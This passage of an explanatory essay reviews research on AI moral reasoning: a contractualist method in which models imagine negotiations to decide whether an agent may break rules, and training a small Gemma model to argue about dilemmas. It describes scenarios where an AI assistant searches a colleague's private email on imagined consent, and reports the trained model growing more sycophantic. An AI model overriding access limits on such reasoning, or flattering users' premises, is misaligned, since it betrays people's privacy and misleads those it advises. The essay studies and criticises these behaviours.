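| You answer every call | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
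| You never answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Your boss texts "urgent" first, and you answer those calls | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

Adding up the gains would favour answering every call because your boss benefits so much, whereas multiplying them favours the text message, which leaves both of you much better off.

A system can't usually calculate this exactly, so Levine and colleagues propose choosing the method with the highest value of

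expected mutual benefit − cost of using the method.

Suppose imagining a negotiation takes effort equivalent to 3 units of benefit. The system should just apply the rule if the negotiation would raise the expected benefit from 18 to 20, but it should imagine the negotiation if the benefit would rise from 9 to 20.

Levine and colleagues suggest basing the numbers on people's preferences or welfare. A system that doesn't ask the people concerned has to guess, with the same risk of stereotyping as in training with simulated stakeholders. The result also depends on what would happen without an agreement. An employee who would be sacked for refusing gains a lot from almost any arrangement that lets him keep his job, so a bad deal can look mutually beneficial. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, but deciding what counts as coercion takes moral judgement.

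To test the idea, they ran DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on stories in which an AI agent could break a rule while the person the rule protects is unreachable. Breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone in the 120 "hard" stories, but does serious harm and brings one party a small benefit in the 120 "easy" ones. They used different prompts to tell the models to follow simple rules, to imagine a negotiation, or to choose between these methods. They also used a minimal prompt, in which they only asked for an answer.

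Following rules took little computation and worked on the easy stories, but often failed on the hard ones. Imagining a negotiation gave nearly perfect results on both, but took the most computation. Letting the model choose came between the two in computation and accuracy, and seemed to help o4-mini the most.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem, because the researchers used the contractualist standard to set the correct answers. They counted breaking the rule as right in every hard story and wrong in every easy one. The negotiation prompt also told models to treat whatever the imagined bargainers agreed on as the moral answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply the standard when told to, but not that the standard is right.

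Some of the answers are disputable. In one hard story, an AI assistant could search a colleague's private email archive for a work message that would save a project and the team's bonuses. The "correct" answer is that it should, since she would supposedly consent. Perhaps she would, but many people would want to be asked, and an agent that can excuse itself by imagining their consent is hard to trust with private files. The prompt also told the bargainers to assume that their decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent, which is a strange assumption for a widely used AI system that may make the same decision in thousands of offices.

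For ordinary advice, the instruction about choosing a method matters most. Models were instructed to apply a rule if a case was standard or the stakes were low, and to imagine a negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Most everyday questions look standard, so a model would apply a rule to them. The technician's question also looks standard unless the model takes the rota into account. A model that overlooked the rota would treat the question as not needing careful thought and tell him to ignore the phone.

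### Rewarding good arguments

If verdicts alone leave out people's reasons, developers could reward a model's reasoning. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether training a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to argue better about moral dilemmas would also make it judge better.

For training material, they had a larger Gemma model extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and translate each one into logic. If P describes the situation and D₁ and D₂ are two duties, a program checked that

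- P and D₁ can both be true
- P and D₂ can both be true
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true.

The check passed 156 of 185 candidate cases. It removes cases in which a compromise would satisfy both duties, because the model could otherwise earn a reward by avoiding the choice between them. But in everyday life, such a compromise is often the best advice. If your sister needs help on the Saturday you promised to work, a good adviser might suggest a sitter. The check also can't determine which duty matters more, only that the two conflict.

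For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical viewpoints, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics. It then compared the eight arguments from each viewpoint in pairs, judging each of the 28 pairs in both orders, for 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

To turn the results into scores, they used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

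P(argument i beats argument j) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)]

The scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, and ν is a number greater than 1 that allows for ties. With ν = 1.5, two equally good arguments would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments that scored above the average of the other seven, after an adjustment for length. This is still a form of preference optimisation, but with the model being trained in place of the human raters.

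The researchers compared the model's preferences with people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. Before training, the model preferred the same argument whichever order the two appeared in for about two-thirds of the pairs. On those pairs, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.3% when people strongly preferred one argument and fell to 55.0%, little better than chance, when they were almost evenly divided. People were rating how good the arguments were, not whether their conclusions were right.

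The table shows what happened on tests that weren't part of the training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with both parties to the same conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

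The model became much steadier and more direct, but no better at resisting flattery and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It also accepted users' assumptions more often. The model itself scored the rows on indirect advice and framing, so those exact percentages are weak evidence, but a larger model's scores for the same replies changed in the same directions.

The training led the model to use "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, whichever ethical theory it was arguing from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reason from the premise in the prompt, because that is the easiest one to use. If you ask how to deal with your selfish sister, such a model may tell you firmly what you must do without asking whether she is selfish.

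Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples in its prompt had a similar effect on consistency. With the examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with both parties in 26.8% of conflicts, well below the trained model's 44.0%. The examples reduced this kind of sycophancy but greatly increased another, as the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

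Two variations on the main experiment gave almost the same consistency and somewhat more siding with both parties. One replaced the novels with artificial dilemmas, and the other rewarded the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answers. The researchers ran each version once, on one small model, and did not ask people to rate the trained model's arguments. A larger model or a separate judge might give better results.

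The experiment still shows a risk in testing moral advice by swapping the options around, because the trained model would look more reliable on such a test even though its judgement hadn't improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues worry that an adviser like this would use confident language to support whatever premises its users bring, and that the same method could produce persuasive excuses for a verdict somebody had already chosen. They decided not to release the trained models.
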